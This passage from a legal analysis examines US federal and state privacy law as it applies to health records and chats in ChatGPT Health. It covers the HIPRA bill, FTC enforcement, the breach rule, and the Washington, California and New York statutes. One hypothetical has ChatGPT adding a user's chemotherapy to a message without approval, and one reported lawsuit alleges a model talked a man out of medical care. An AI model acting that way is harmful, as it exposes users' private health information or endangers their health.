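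EPIC favours broader reform. *Beyond HIPAA* (Geoghegan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) calls for rethinking how privacy laws apply to health data. Geoghegan complained in January that the United States has no comprehensive privacy law. Such a law could cover both typed symptoms and synced lab results, which would suit a chatbot better than rules based on where information came from. However, Congress has tried for years without passing one.

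b.well would leave consumer apps to the Federal Trade Commission and the states. That requires no new legislation, and it lets regulators act against a company that breaks its word. But a company can often avoid breaking its word by promising less, as OpenAI did in November. Rights under state law also depend on where the user lives.

A new law with fixed limits on use would be the best of these remedies, because it would apply whatever a company wrote in its notice. The closest bill in Congress is the Health Information Privacy Reform Act, which Senator Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican, introduced in November 2025. It would leave HIPAA's list of covered entities unchanged and direct HHS to write separate rules for companies outside it. According to JD Supra's *Senator Cassidy Introduces Sweeping Health Privacy Bill*, the bill as introduced applied to anyone who "determines the purpose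 and means of processing" the health information it covers. OpenAI would almost certainly fit that description for ChatGPT Health.

A Senate committee approved a heavily rewritten version by 22 votes to 0 on 30 July 2026. Alston & Bird's *HIPRA Advances Out of Senate HELP Committee* (2026) describes several changes that would matter to ChatGPT users:

- Companies could not collect, use or keep more health information than reasonably necessary, with some exceptions.
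- They would need written authorisation to sell, license or transfer it, or to use it for marketing, and users could revoke that authorisation.
- They could not give it to a government body without a warrant, subpoena, court order or similar legal demand.
- HHS would have to write binding rules on how much health data companies may use to train and run AI models, and review them at least every three years.
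- Removing HIPAA's 18 identifiers would no longer be enough to de-identify data; an expert would have to assess the risk of identifying people.

The third provision would restrict OpenAI's freedom to report users to the police on its own judgement. The fourth could limit or reverse the November training change, but the bill leaves that decision to HHS. The fifth is stricter than HIPAA, so the law could hold a chatbot company to a higher standard than a hospital.

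The committee's rewritten bill also drops a useful, separate notice requirement. The original would have required companies to tell people that HIPAA would no longer protect the records they were transferring, as the Senate HELP Committee's *S. 3097, Health Information Privacy Reform Act* explains. A plain sentence on the connection screen would have cost OpenAI almost nothing and corrected a common misunderstanding as people connected their records.

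Cassidy's committee also voted 22 to 1 in February to approve a health-care cybersecurity bill. That bill is aimed at health-care companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *Senate Advances Bipartisan Health Care Cybersecurity Reform* (2026), so it would do little to protect the copy of a record in ChatGPT.

The privacy bill has been pending before the full Senate since 4 August, the date of the last action listed in IFEBP's *Health Information Privacy Reform Act*, a tracking page that uses congressional data. The Senate does not appear to have voted on it by early December. If both chambers don't pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Even if it became law this month, HHS would have 18 months to write the rules, so Health users might not learn what OpenAI may do with their records until mid-2028.

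## Federal consumer-protection law: broken promises and breach notices

Congress has not passed a privacy law for consumer health apps, so the main federal check on OpenAI's handling of Health data is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices, which lets the FTC hold a company to its privacy statements. The FTC also enforces the Health Breach Notification Rule, which requires companies not covered by HIPAA to tell people when someone obtains their health records without permission.

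### Deception and unfairness

Under a 1983 FTC policy, a company deceives consumers if it says or omits something in a way that is likely to mislead people acting reasonably. The statement or omission must also be material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone.

Nothing suggests that OpenAI trained its models in August on conversations that used connected records. If it had, the case that it broke a promise would be simple, because in July it had ruled out such training whatever the user's settings, and some people probably connected their hospital records because of that.

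To prove that a practice is unfair, the FTC must show that it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company made a false statement. A company that promised nothing about security and then left patients' charts on an open server might have acted unfairly without deceiving anyone.

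The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It usually negotiates an order and can seek fines if the company later breaks it. The Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* also made it harder for the agency to win refunds in court. But a first violation of the breach rule can bring civil penalties, so OpenAI has a financial interest in whether that rule covers Health.

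### Four cases against health apps

| Company | What the FTC alleged | Law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flo Health, a period tracker (2021) | It promised to keep health data private, then passed details such as pregnancies to Facebook, Google and others | Section 5 | No payment; Flo had to notify users and get consent before sharing health data |
| GoodRx, a drug-discount service (February 2023) | It disclosed users' medications and health conditions to advertising platforms | Section 5 and the breach rule | $1.5 million penalty |
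| BetterHelp, an online counselling service (March 2023) | It gave Facebook, Snapchat and others users' email addresses and intake answers for advertising | Section 5 | $7.8 million, for refunds |
| Premom, an ovulation tracker (May 2023) | It disclosed health data to Google, the analytics company AppsFlyer and companies in China | Section 5 and the breach rule | $100,000 penalty |

In each of these cases, the company shared the data itself, after telling users it wouldn't, rather than losing it to a hacker. Premom is the most similar to ChatGPT Health because its users could also import data from Apple Health.

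These cases may not fully apply to OpenAI, for two reasons. First, all four companies settled, so no court tested the FTC's reading of the law, and GoodRx publicly disputed that the breach rule applied to it. Second, the allegations concerned data that went to other companies, whereas OpenAI's November change is mainly about what OpenAI itself does with conversations it already holds.

### Whether Health is a personal health record

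The FTC's *Health Breach Notification Rule*, in force as amended since July 2024, protects information in a "personal health record". This is an electronic record of a person's identifiable health information that the person controls or that a company manages primarily for them. It must also have "the technical capacity to draw information from multiple sources".

Health fits this definition well. It can draw on hospitals, Apple Health and Health Connect, and users choose the sources and correct the medication list. Someone who connects only one hospital still has a personal health record, because the definition depends on what the product can do. The FTC applies the same reasoning to a diet app that can sync with fitness trackers, even for users who don't own one.

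A "vendor" is a company that offers or maintains a personal health record and isn't acting under HIPAA. That describes OpenAI when it runs Health for consumers. The FTC limits the rule to products that relate "more than tangentially" to health, so OpenAI could object that ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot. A store's app, for example, doesn't become a health record because it lists a pregnancy test among a customer's purchases. But the FTC says the app can become one if the store adds features that it markets for health, and OpenAI markets Health under that name, with its own tab and privacy notice.

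The objection is stronger for someone who hasn't connected anything and describes their headaches in an ordinary chat. In one of the FTC's examples, a website lets people log in, enter symptoms and receive possible diagnoses. The site isn't a personal health record if the user is the only source of information, but it becomes one if it also collects the user's location through a software interface. ChatGPT can draw on many sources, so OpenAI would have to argue that an ordinary chat is only tangentially about health.

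OpenAI's July redesign made it harder to tell what belongs to a personal health record. In January, everything in the separate space could reasonably count as part of the record. Now an HIV result might appear in the synced chart, in a chat about restaurants and in a memory. If a thief stole only the restaurant chat, OpenAI could argue that the thief took nothing from a personal health record. The FTC could cite its guidance that unauthorised access to health information derived from other data may also be a breach.

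### Hospital records and typed symptoms

The rule uses most of HIPAA's definition of protected health information, including the requirement that a provider, health plan, employer or clearinghouse created or received the information. A cholesterol result from a hospital clearly qualifies.

The FTC relies on an unusually broad definition of a provider to cover information such as heart-rate readings and headaches that users type in. The definition includes any online service that lets people track conditions, medications, sleep or diet, or that offers other health-related tools. OpenAI would therefore be a provider under this rule, and a symptom would be covered because OpenAI received it.

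Two of the five commissioners, Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, voted against the 2024 amendments. In her dissent, Holyoak called this definition a tautology, because an app maker holds information "received by a provider" only if the app maker counts as the provider. She argued that Congress meant traditional providers such as hospitals and doctors. The majority replied that Congress had listed those providers and then added "any other person furnishing health care services or supplies", which would add nothing if it covered only them.

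Holyoak's view could prevail in court. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in June 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Ferguson has also gained influence as the FTC's chairman, a post he held by February 2026.

Even on Holyoak's reading, the rule would probably cover the medical charts in ChatGPT Health, which are its most sensitive data. Real hospitals create these charts, and a user can connect charts from several hospitals, which also answers her objection that a record should draw *health* information from more than one place. Typed symptoms and step counts might lose protection. The FTC would therefore have a stronger case against OpenAI over a stolen chart than it had against Premom over period dates that users entered themselves.

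### What counts as a breach

Only a breach of "unsecured" information triggers the rule. Information is secured if a company encrypts it to a standard set by the Department of Health and Human Services and keeps the keys somewhere else. OpenAI said in July that it encrypts connected records in transit and at rest (SiliconANGLE, 2026). If a thief stole a disk of those records without the keys, and the encryption met the standard, OpenAI wouldn't have to notify anyone under this rule.

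Encryption helps less when someone gets in through ChatGPT itself, which has to decrypt data to use it. In March 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's chats. A similar bug today could reveal a diagnosis through a title such as "Starting HIV medication", even if OpenAI had encrypted every disk.

A breach occurs when someone acquires the information without the individual's authorisation. The FTC presumes that a person who had unauthorised access also acquired the data, unless the company has reliable evidence otherwise. For example, if an employee loses a laptop full of records and it is later recovered, an examination might show that nobody opened the files. OpenAI's access logs could provide similar evidence if an employee opened the wrong person's chat. This would be a breach if the employee read any of the chat, but not if they closed it without reading.

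The 2024 amendments make clear that a company's own unauthorised disclosure is a breach too. The FTC chose not to define authorisation. It considers what the company told people and what they would reasonably expect, and it doesn't accept a disclosure buried in a long privacy policy as a meaningful choice. A company may share records with a contractor without separate consent if three conditions hold:

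- the product needs the contractor's work, or the user asked for it
- the contract forbids the contractor from using the data for anything else
- the company tells users clearly and prominently what the sharing is for

A contractor that fetches a patient's records from a hospital easily meets the first condition, and OpenAI says its vendors act only on its instructions. The third condition is less certain because OpenAI's November notice lists hosting, customer service and safety monitoring as examples of vendors' work, but not fetching records.

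ChatGPT can send messages, so it could disclose health information without the user's consent. The FTC didn't discuss this possibility. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT to tell Sam that they'll miss training, and ChatGPT adds that the user has started chemotherapy. Because the user never agreed to share that, the message could be a breach affecting one person under the rule's wording. OpenAI would have a good defense if the user had seen and approved the message, but a weaker one if ChatGPT had sent it without asking.

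### Who must be told, and when

| Who gives notice | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Each affected US citizen or resident | Without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovery |
| OpenAI | The FTC, if the breach affects 500 or more people | At the same time as the individuals |
| OpenAI | The FTC, if it affects fewer than 500 | In a yearly log, within 60 days of the end of the year |
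| OpenAI | Prominent news media in a state, if it affects 500 or more residents | Within 60 days of discovery |
| A contractor, such as b.well if it still fetches records | OpenAI | Within 60 days of discovery |

The notice period starts when any employee or agent of the company, other than the culprit, knew of the breach or should have known. If a thief stole records from b.well, b.well would have up to 60 days to tell OpenAI, which might then have another 60 to tell users, so users could wait four months. The wait would be shorter if b.well counted as OpenAI's agent, because OpenAI's notice period would then start when b.well knew of the breach.

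The notice must describe what happened, list the kinds of information involved, and explain how people can protect themselves. It must also name any outside company that obtained the data, if OpenAI knows which company it was and naming it wouldn't create a risk. Police can delay a notice that would impede an investigation.

Outside apps can also have duties under the breach-notice rule. The FTC says a grocery-delivery service can be covered if it reads health information from someone's record or offers its service through the record's website or app, but not merely because it sends a list of purchases to a diet app. Instacart may have met the second condition in January, when users could connect it inside the Health space.

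A company that fails to give notice faces civil penalties, which in 2025 could reach $53,088 per violation. Settlements can fall far below the maximum. GoodRx's $1.5 million penalty came to about three cents for each of the more than 55 million people who, according to the FTC, had visited or used its website or apps since 2017.

OpenAI doesn't mention the breach rule in its November notice. The FTC does not appear to have said publicly whether it considers ChatGPT Health a personal health record.

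### Applying weaker terms to data collected under stronger ones

The FTC has objected to retroactive privacy changes for more than twenty years. In 2004 it brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading programme. The company had promised not to rent out customers' information, rented it out anyway, and then rewrote its policy to allow this. The FTC called it unfair to apply the new policy to information customers had provided under the old one. Gateway gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

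A 2023 case against 1Health, a genetic-testing company formerly called Vitagene, is closer to ChatGPT Health because it involved sensitive medical data. In 2020 the company expanded the types of businesses it could share customers' data with to include supermarket chains and supplement makers. According to the FTC, it did not notify existing customers or ask for their consent. 1Health paid $75,000 to settle this and other charges.

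The FTC's *AI (and other) Companies* (2024), a post on the agency's technology blog, applied the same principle to AI. According to Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Guidelines on Using Consumer Data for New AI Projects*, the post's central point is that a company may act unfairly or deceptively if it expands its use of existing data without consent, for instance to train AI. A quiet update to the privacy policy isn't enough. VentureBeat's *The FTC warned about 'quiet' TOS changes for AI training* quotes the FTC's warning that a company that goes back on its privacy promises "risks running afoul of the law".

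A blog post doesn't bind courts, and Gateway and 1Health both settled. The principle is still sensible, because a strict promise would do little to protect people if a company could collect their medical records under it and relax it afterwards.

### Testing the November change

How this principle applies to OpenAI's new training terms depends on when a conversation took place and what the user knew.

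**Conversations before 19 November.** The case against OpenAI is strongest if the company has since trained on a chat that its July promise covered, such as a man's August conversation about a biopsy report. The FTC could call this training deceptive, because OpenAI broke a promise he may have relied on, or unfair, because he couldn't reasonably have avoided it.

OpenAI could answer that the notice doesn't mention old chats and that the company applies the new terms only to new ones. If that is true, it has broken no promise about the August chat. Even if OpenAI did use that chat, it could argue that adjusting a model's internal numbers injures nobody, while better answers about biopsies help many patients. The FTC could reply that a contractor might have read the chat during that work, and that the agency counts a small harm to many people as substantial. An investigator would first need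 to find out which chats OpenAI has used since November, which outsiders can't do.

**Conversations after the change.** A woman who first connected her hospital on 1 December did so under the new terms. OpenAI may offer new customers less protection, as long as it describes that protection accurately. The FTC could still examine how the notice reads. The notice gives the promise about synced data first and the rule on conversations in the next sentence. Someone who stopped after the promise might think that OpenAI would not train on their lab results in any form. A reasonable reader would probably read both sentences, so OpenAI has the stronger argument.

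A new conversation can also contain old data. If the woman had connected her hospital in August and asked in December about last year's cholesterol result, the chat would be new, but she would have provided the result under the July promise. The FTC could argue that the promise covers any conversation that uses data she provided while it was in force. OpenAI could say that it promised to exclude two separate things, the records and the conversations, and that it still excludes the records. Neither Gateway nor 1Health settles this, because the companies in those cases didn't need a new conversation to use the data.

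**Existing users who saw no notice.** Many people connected a hospital before November and kept asking questions afterwards without learning that anything had changed. Their new chats don't raise the same retroactivity problem, but these users may still believe OpenAI's July statement that the setting made no difference to such chats. The FTC could treat OpenAI's silence as a misleading omission, because OpenAI created that belief and failed to correct it.

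OpenAI could argue that it published a dated notice, updated its help page and let users turn the setting off. That defence would be much stronger if it had also sent every Health user a clearly worded email before the change, because people can't opt out of a change they don't know about. OpenAI wouldn't necessarily have needed their consent for future chats.

If the FTC brought a case and won, OpenAI might have to do more than delete the chats. In 2022, the company formerly known as Weight Watchers settled charges that its Kurbo app had collected children's data without proper parental consent. It paid $1.5 million and had to destroy any algorithms derived from that data. OpenAI would fight such an order hard, because it can't easily remove a few thousand conversations from a finished model, and retraining a large one is very expensive. A settlement would more likely require it to leave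 the old chats out of future training.

### Whether training could itself be a breach

In its commentary on the 2024 amendments to its breach rule, the FTC wrote that a breach "could include unauthorized uses", for instance when a company obtains data for one legitimate purpose and later uses it for another that the individual didn't authorise. This could make the rule much broader. Training on the August biopsy chat might fit that description. If so, OpenAI would have had to notify everyone affected within 60 days or face possible penalties.

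Wyrick Robbins' *Don't Call It a Breach Rule*, a law firm's analysis, reads the amended rule this way and calls it a "backdoor privacy regulation". That description fits the commentary, but the regulation gives the theory less support. It defines a breach as the *acquisition* of information without authorisation and requires notice to people whose data an "unauthorized person" acquired. OpenAI already had the chat, with the man's permission. The FTC would have to argue that OpenAI became an unauthorised person when it put the chat to a new use, or that a contractor did by reading it. Neither GoodRx nor Premom involved such an argument, and a chairman who voted against the amendments is unlikely to be eager to make it. Section 5 suits this dispute better.

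### Complaints so far, and who can bring a case

No federal complaint or lawsuit specifically about ChatGPT Health's privacy terms appears to have become public by early December 2026. SiliconANGLE reported that Scott Winters, a former Florida pastor, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 22 July, the day before Health in ChatGPT launched, but his suit concerns medical advice rather than privacy. He says that an older model, GPT-4o, talked him out of getting care for a condition that nearly killed him.

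Scott and Gillibrand (2026), who lead the Senate's committee on ageing, wrote to Ferguson in February with concerns about how chatbots affect the safety of older adults and people with disabilities. In March, PYMNTS's *Senators Demand Answers on AI and Health Data Privacy* (2026) reported on the gap between the rules for doctors and those for fitness trackers, nutrition apps and DNA tests.

In July 2023, the FTC opened an investigation into OpenAI's privacy practices and false statements by ChatGPT. In September 2025, it ordered OpenAI and six other companies to provide information about chatbots that act as companions, including how the companies use personal information from conversations. The 2025 inquiry focused on children and teenagers. It predates ChatGPT Health but has become more relevant to the product since OpenAI opened Health to teenagers.

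A ChatGPT user can report a broken promise to the FTC but can't sue under Section 5 or the breach rule. The agency decides which cases to pursue, and a change of leadership can alter its priorities. It first enforced the breach rule in 2023, more than thirteen years after issuing the original version.

A bill backed by Senator Elizabeth Warren would give the FTC more than $1 billion over ten years and ban the sale of health and location data, including data from AI services, according to eWeek's *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data*. The money could pay for more investigations. The ban would add little protection against OpenAI's November change, because OpenAI says it doesn't sell this data, and training on a chat isn't a sale.

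Section 5 also gives users little protection against a change that a company announces openly and applies only to new data. Suppose OpenAI emailed every Health user in January 2027 to say that it would train on any hospital records they connected from March. OpenAI could probably go ahead if it kept its earlier promises about records people had already connected, unless the FTC could show that the new practice was unfair in itself.

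## State health-data laws that reach a consumer chatbot

Washington State law requires a company to get people's consent before it uses their health data for a new purpose, so announcing the change is not enough. OpenAI accepts in its notice of 19 November 2026 that some Health information may be "Consumer Health Data" under the laws of Washington and Nevada. An older California medical-privacy law may also apply, but in some states users have little protection beyond federal law and OpenAI's own promises.

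### What Washington protects

The main statute is the *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023). It has applied to large companies since March 2024 and covers any business that operates in the state and decides how to handle people's health data. It protects Washington residents and anyone else whose data a company collects in the state.

Consumer health data is information that can be linked to a person and identifies their "past, present, or future physical or mental health status". It includes diagnoses, prescriptions, symptoms and vital signs, as well as health inferences that a company draws from unrelated information. *Protecting Washingtonians' Personal Health Data and Privacy* (2025), from the Washington State Attorney General's Office, explains that buying toilet paper doesn't ordinarily create health data, but an app that tracks someone's digestion is collecting it. By the same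 logic, a request for low-salt recipes may reveal nothing about a person's health, but if ChatGPT then stores a memory that the user probably has high blood pressure, that memory is likely to be consumer health data.

OpenAI's Health notice covers only the Health plugin, but Washington's definition of consumer health data doesn't depend on which part of ChatGPT someone uses. It also covers what a person in Spokane says about their migraines in an ordinary chat. The Act also protects data that identifies someone seeking "health care services", which it defines to include any service that helps a person learn about their health. ChatGPT Health probably fits that definition, so the fact that someone uses it may be protected.

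However, the Act exempts information that "meets the definition of" protected health information under HIPAA. A hospital's cholesterol result still meets that definition once it is in ChatGPT, where HIPAA's rules don't apply. Read literally, the Act would protect what a user types about their migraines but not their hospital chart, which neither law would cover.

A court would probably reject that result, because the legislature wrote in the Act's opening section that it wanted to protect health data held by apps and websites outside HIPAA. OpenAI could reply that the legislature knew how to limit an exemption to hospitals and their contractors, because it did so in the next clause, which covers mixed data. Users have the better argument, but no court appears to have settled the point.

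### Consent, deletion and sale

Under the Act, a company may collect health data only with consent for a specified purpose, or to the extent necessary to provide something the person has requested. Sharing the data with another company requires separate consent or the same kind of necessity. The Act defines "collect" unusually broadly, to include accessing, keeping, inferring and processing data "in any manner".

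Consent must be a "clear affirmative act" that is specific, informed and opt-in. Accepting general terms of use or closing a pop-up doesn't count. The company must first explain what data it wants, how it will use the data, what kinds of companies will receive it and how to withdraw consent.

When someone connects their hospital records and asks about their cholesterol, OpenAI can argue that it needs the records to answer. It would have a harder time arguing that ChatGPT needs an HIV result to suggest a restaurant. To use the result that way, OpenAI would probably have to rely on the permission the user gave when connecting the records, and a court could ask whether that permission was specific enough.

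Washington users can also demand a copy of their data and a list of every outside company and affiliate that received it. OpenAI has 45 days to comply and can extend that once by another 45. When a user requests deletion, OpenAI has up to six months to delete the data from backups. It must also pass the request on to contractors and other recipients, which must delete their copies too. One request should therefore remove the copy held by an intermediary such as b.well and anything OpenAI sent to an outside app, which deleting a chat in ChatGPT does not do. The Act has no exception for court orders to preserve data, though a federal order like the one in the New York Times case would presumably override it.

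Under the Act, selling health data requires a signed authorisation that names the buyer and expires after a year, and a company can't refuse service to people who don't sign. A transfer in a merger or bankruptcy doesn't count as a sale, so users couldn't block one, but the new owner would have to follow the Act.

The Act also limits what OpenAI may volunteer to the police. Its exception for reporting crimes covers only conduct that is illegal under Washington or federal law, and the company has to prove that the exception applies. If a woman from a state that bans abortion asked ChatGPT about arranging one while visiting Seattle, OpenAI couldn't use this exception to report her on the grounds that she had broken her home state's law.

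### Does training on a quoted record need consent?

Suppose a man in Tacoma asks ChatGPT whether his LDL of 162 is high, and it quotes last year's figure from his hospital record. He hasn't changed the model-improvement setting, which is on by default, so OpenAI's November terms allow the company to train on the conversation. The Act treats processing as collection, and training is a form of processing, so OpenAI needs either his consent or a good argument that the training is necessary to provide the service he requested.

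On the stricter reading, training on his chat isn't necessary to provide the service he requested, because ChatGPT explained his cholesterol before any training took place. Training may improve its answers next year, but being useful doesn't make it necessary. OpenAI would therefore need his opt-in consent, and a setting that was already on can't supply it, because he took no action to agree. Even if he had switched it on himself, his consent would be valid only if OpenAI had told him that the setting covered chats quoting his medical records. Contractors who read such chats to improve the models would need the same justification, since the Act limits staff access to what the consent or the requested service requires.

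On the looser reading, he requested an assistant that people expect to improve, and OpenAI can't correct the assistant's mistakes with medical records without learning from real conversations about those records. Training would then be part of the service. OpenAI would be offering the setting voluntarily, and could leave it on by default or even remove it.

The stricter reading is much stronger, mainly because of how OpenAI runs Health. People who turn the setting off can still use Health. From July to November, OpenAI offered the feature while promising not to train on anyone's conversations about connected records. OpenAI would struggle to persuade a judge that Health can't work without this training.

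OpenAI's best defence may be de-identification. The Act doesn't apply to data that nobody could reasonably link to a person, if the company publicly commits not to re-identify it and binds any recipients to the same standard. If OpenAI met that standard before training on the Tacoma chat, it might not need consent for the training itself, but it would still have to justify processing the original chat to remove his identity. OpenAI's promise to reduce personal information in its training data doesn't meet that standard.

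The case for consent is even stronger for chats from before 19 November. A separate rule in the Act bars a company from using health data for a purpose missing from its privacy policy unless it first both discloses the purpose and obtains affirmative consent. The consent requirement would have no effect if publishing a new policy were enough, which weakens any argument that OpenAI can rely on its revised notice. OpenAI could also argue that its general privacy policy always disclosed the purpose. There is no evidence that OpenAI has since trained on an identifiable August chat about a Washington user's biopsy, but if it has, it has probably violated the Act.

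### Nevada's version

Nevada's SB 370, also passed in 2023, likewise requires consent or necessity, and Inside Privacy's *New York governor vetoes restrictive health privacy law* treats it as closely similar to the Washington Act. Nevada defines health data more narrowly, as information that a company *uses* to identify someone's health status. A synced lab result almost certainly qualifies, but a mention of migraines in a conversation about flights might not if ChatGPT does nothing with it.

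Nevada also doesn't let individuals sue under the law. If the man with the high LDL lived in Reno, he could complain to the state's attorney general, but the office might not take up the case. Morrison Foerster's *New York's NYHIPA Faces Veto Calls* (2025) adds Connecticut to the states with broad protection for consumer health data. Connecticut also leaves enforcement to its attorney general.

### California's medical-privacy law

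California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act (CMIA) mainly regulates doctors, hospitals and health plans, but it also treats some other businesses as health-care providers. One clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 56.06*, covers a business "organized for the purpose of maintaining medical information" for patients or their doctors. OpenAI doesn't easily fit that description because it does so many other things.

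A second clause, more promising for users, covers businesses that offer consumers software "designed to maintain medical information", in the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' (2026) summary. It applies only if the software makes that information available so that people can manage it, or for diagnosing, treating or managing a medical condition.

The Health tab appears to be software of this kind, for much the same reasons that it appears to be a personal health record under the FTC's breach rule. OpenAI's statement that Health isn't for diagnosis or treatment does little to exclude it, because software qualifies if it helps people manage their information.

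OpenAI could answer that the software in question is ChatGPT, which it designed for conversation. It could also argue that the existing clause doesn't cover personal health record software, since legislators proposed bills that would have added it expressly. LegiScan's *CA AB384* records a proposal from the 2019–20 session to cover businesses that offer "personal health record software", and Covington's *Proposed bill would expand the scope of the CMIA* (2021) describes another.

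That argument has some force, but legislators often spell out what they think a law already means. In 2026, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed a bill to "clarify" that the CMIA covers information in health-care chatbots. It isn't clear whether the bill became law. Even without it, the CMIA probably covers the charts in the Health tab, but it's much less certain whether it covers ordinary chats about health.

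Legal protection also depends on where the information came from. The CMIA's definition of medical information centres on information that a provider holds or that came from one, so a hospital's cholesterol result fits easily. A headache that a user types in may fit only if OpenAI counts as a provider. In California, a hospital record is therefore more likely to be protected than a typed symptom. In Washington, OpenAI could argue that the record is exempt because it came from a hospital.

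If the CMIA applies, OpenAI must keep medical information as confidential as a doctor must and faces the same penalties, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. It does not become a health-care provider under other laws. Unless another law allows it, OpenAI also can't use the information for purposes unnecessary to a patient's care without express authorisation. As in Washington, a setting that is on by default would be poor evidence that a user authorised training.

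In California, patients can sue over the negligent release of their information and claim $1,000 each in nominal damages, according to Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2025* (2025). If negligence let a thief take and read 100,000 patients' records, the damages could total $100 million. But California courts have made these claims harder by requiring evidence that someone actually viewed the records.

### California's general privacy law

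Epstein Becker Green's *Health care without the hospital* lists the California Consumer Privacy Act among the laws that may protect ChatGPT Health users. That law doesn't apply to medical information that California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act (CMIA) already governs, so it would mainly protect information the CMIA leaves out, such as symptoms that users type into the chatbot.

California's law mostly lets people opt out, while Washington requires companies to ask first. Californians can tell a business to correct their information, stop selling or sharing it, and limit its use of sensitive information, including health data. The right to limit may not stop OpenAI from training on health chats, because the law lets a business keep using sensitive information to improve its own service, and OpenAI could say that training does this. Turning off "Improve the model for everyone"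 may therefore protect Californians better than exercising this right.

### The same record in three states

Suppose three people have identical accounts, one in Tacoma, one in Fresno and one in a state with neither a health-data law nor a general privacy law. On 1 December 2026, each connected a hospital to the account and asked about an LDL of 162. Each also mentioned chest pain when climbing stairs and left the model-improvement setting on.

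| | Washington | California | State without such a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law cover the hospital result? | Probably, despite the HIPAA exemption | Probably, under the CMIA | No state health-data law applies |
| Does it cover the typed chest pain? | Yes | Under the general privacy law, if not the CMIA | No state health-data law applies |
| May OpenAI train on the identifiable chat? | Probably not without opt-in consent | Probably not, if the CMIA applies; otherwise yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, under OpenAI's November terms |
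| Can the user require deletion? | Yes, including copies held by recipients | Generally yes under the general privacy law, with exceptions | Only as OpenAI's own terms provide |
| Can the user sue under these laws? | Yes, if the violation caused a financial or property loss | Yes, for negligent release under the CMIA | No |

All three see the same settings and can use the same privacy portal. The differences would matter most if OpenAI withdrew one of those choices or refused a request. The man in Tacoma could then cite a statute. The third user would have to show that OpenAI had deceived them or treated them unfairly, and might need the FTC or a state attorney general to act. Sara Geoghegan complained to The Record that ChatGPT is bound only by its own promises, which is closest to true for this user.

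### Few lawsuits so far

People can sue under Washington's Act because a violation of it counts as a violation of the state's general consumer-protection law. That law requires a plaintiff to show injury to "business or property", so distress alone isn't enough. A paying subscriber could argue that they wouldn't have bought ChatGPT Plus had they known about the training. Someone on the free plan would find it harder to identify a loss. OpenAI's US terms have included an arbitration clause, which could keep many disputes out of court.

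On 10 February 2025, a Washington resident filed the first private suit under the Act, suing Amazon on behalf of herself and others (Orrick, *First Lawsuit Filed Under Washington's My Health My Data Act*, 2025). She alleged that Amazon's advertising software, embedded in other companies' phone apps, collected people's locations and other data without consent. She also alleged that Amazon used the data for targeted advertising (Goldstein-Street, *Lawsuit against Amazon provides first test of WA's health data privacy law*, 2025). Amazon denies the allegations.

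The Amazon case isn't an ideal test of the Act. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Amazon faces lawsuit under Washington's My Health My Data privacy law* notes that the complaint contains no claim that Amazon linked anyone's location to a medical facility, so the data may not be health data. A case about ChatGPT Health wouldn't have that weakness, because a chat that quotes an LDL reading is plainly about health. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have issued a ruling in the Amazon case that interprets the Act.

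*Washington's attorney general reflects on state's privacy legislation and enforcement* (Bracy, 2026) reports that businesses had feared many lawsuits, but few have followed. Washington has also done little public enforcement. Attorney General Nick Brown said in October that the law was "still relatively new" and that he preferred to resolve problems without going to court, though more cases might come. His office had called in August for stronger consent requirements. Until someone enforces the existing requirements, companies have little guidance on what they must do, and OpenAI has less reason to adopt the stricter reading.

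Older laws may not fill the gap. In October, Washington's Supreme Court held that the state's privacy act, a separate statute, didn't stop Seattle Children's Hospital from using Meta's tracking tool on its public website. Parents had alleged that the tool sent their searches to Meta, according to Law360's *Wash. Justices Say Privacy Act Doesn't Bar Hospital Pixel Use*.

### New York's second attempt

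New York's legislature passed a health-privacy bill in January 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it that December. She wrote that its "definitions and scope are broad" and could create uncertainty for consumers and businesses (Healthcare Brew, *New York governor vetoes health data privacy bill*, 2026). The bill's sponsors, Liz Krueger and Linda Rosenthal, accused her of putting "the interests of Big Tech" first (*Statement From Senator Liz Krueger And Assemblymember Linda Rosenthal On Governor's Veto*, 2025).

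New York Democrats introduced a revised health-data privacy bill on 20 February 2026, without some of the language that business groups had opposed. The version Governor Hochul vetoed would have made companies wait at least 24 hours before asking a customer for consent, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Democrats Push New Health Data Privacy Bill After Hochul Veto* (2026). That rule would have been a poor fit for a chatbot, since someone worried about a test result wants an answer the same evening.

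Nixon Peabody's *New York renews push to enact consumer health information privacy act* (2026) describes the new version of the bill. A company could use health information to provide a service someone requested and for certain internal operations without authorisation, but would need authorisation for marketing or research. Any authorisation would have to be separate from other agreements and expire within a year. Account settings would have to list each authorised use with a one-click way to revoke it, so a ChatGPT user might see model training listed separately and switch it off there.

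OpenAI could still argue that training is an internal operation, but the state might call it research. The bill treats hospital records more clearly than Washington's law does, because its main HIPAA exemption depends on who holds the information. The exemption would cover a hospital's chart but not OpenAI's copy of it. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 per violation.

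The legislature passed the revised bill in 2026. ATA Action (2026), a telehealth lobby group, asked Hochul on 1 July to veto it. The New York Civil Liberties Union is urging her to sign it (*Tell Governor Hochul to Sign These Bills*). Legislators must send her the session's remaining bills by the end of the calendar year, according to NYSAFP (2026), which represents the state's family doctors. She doesn't appear to have signed or vetoed this one by early December.

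### Other new state laws

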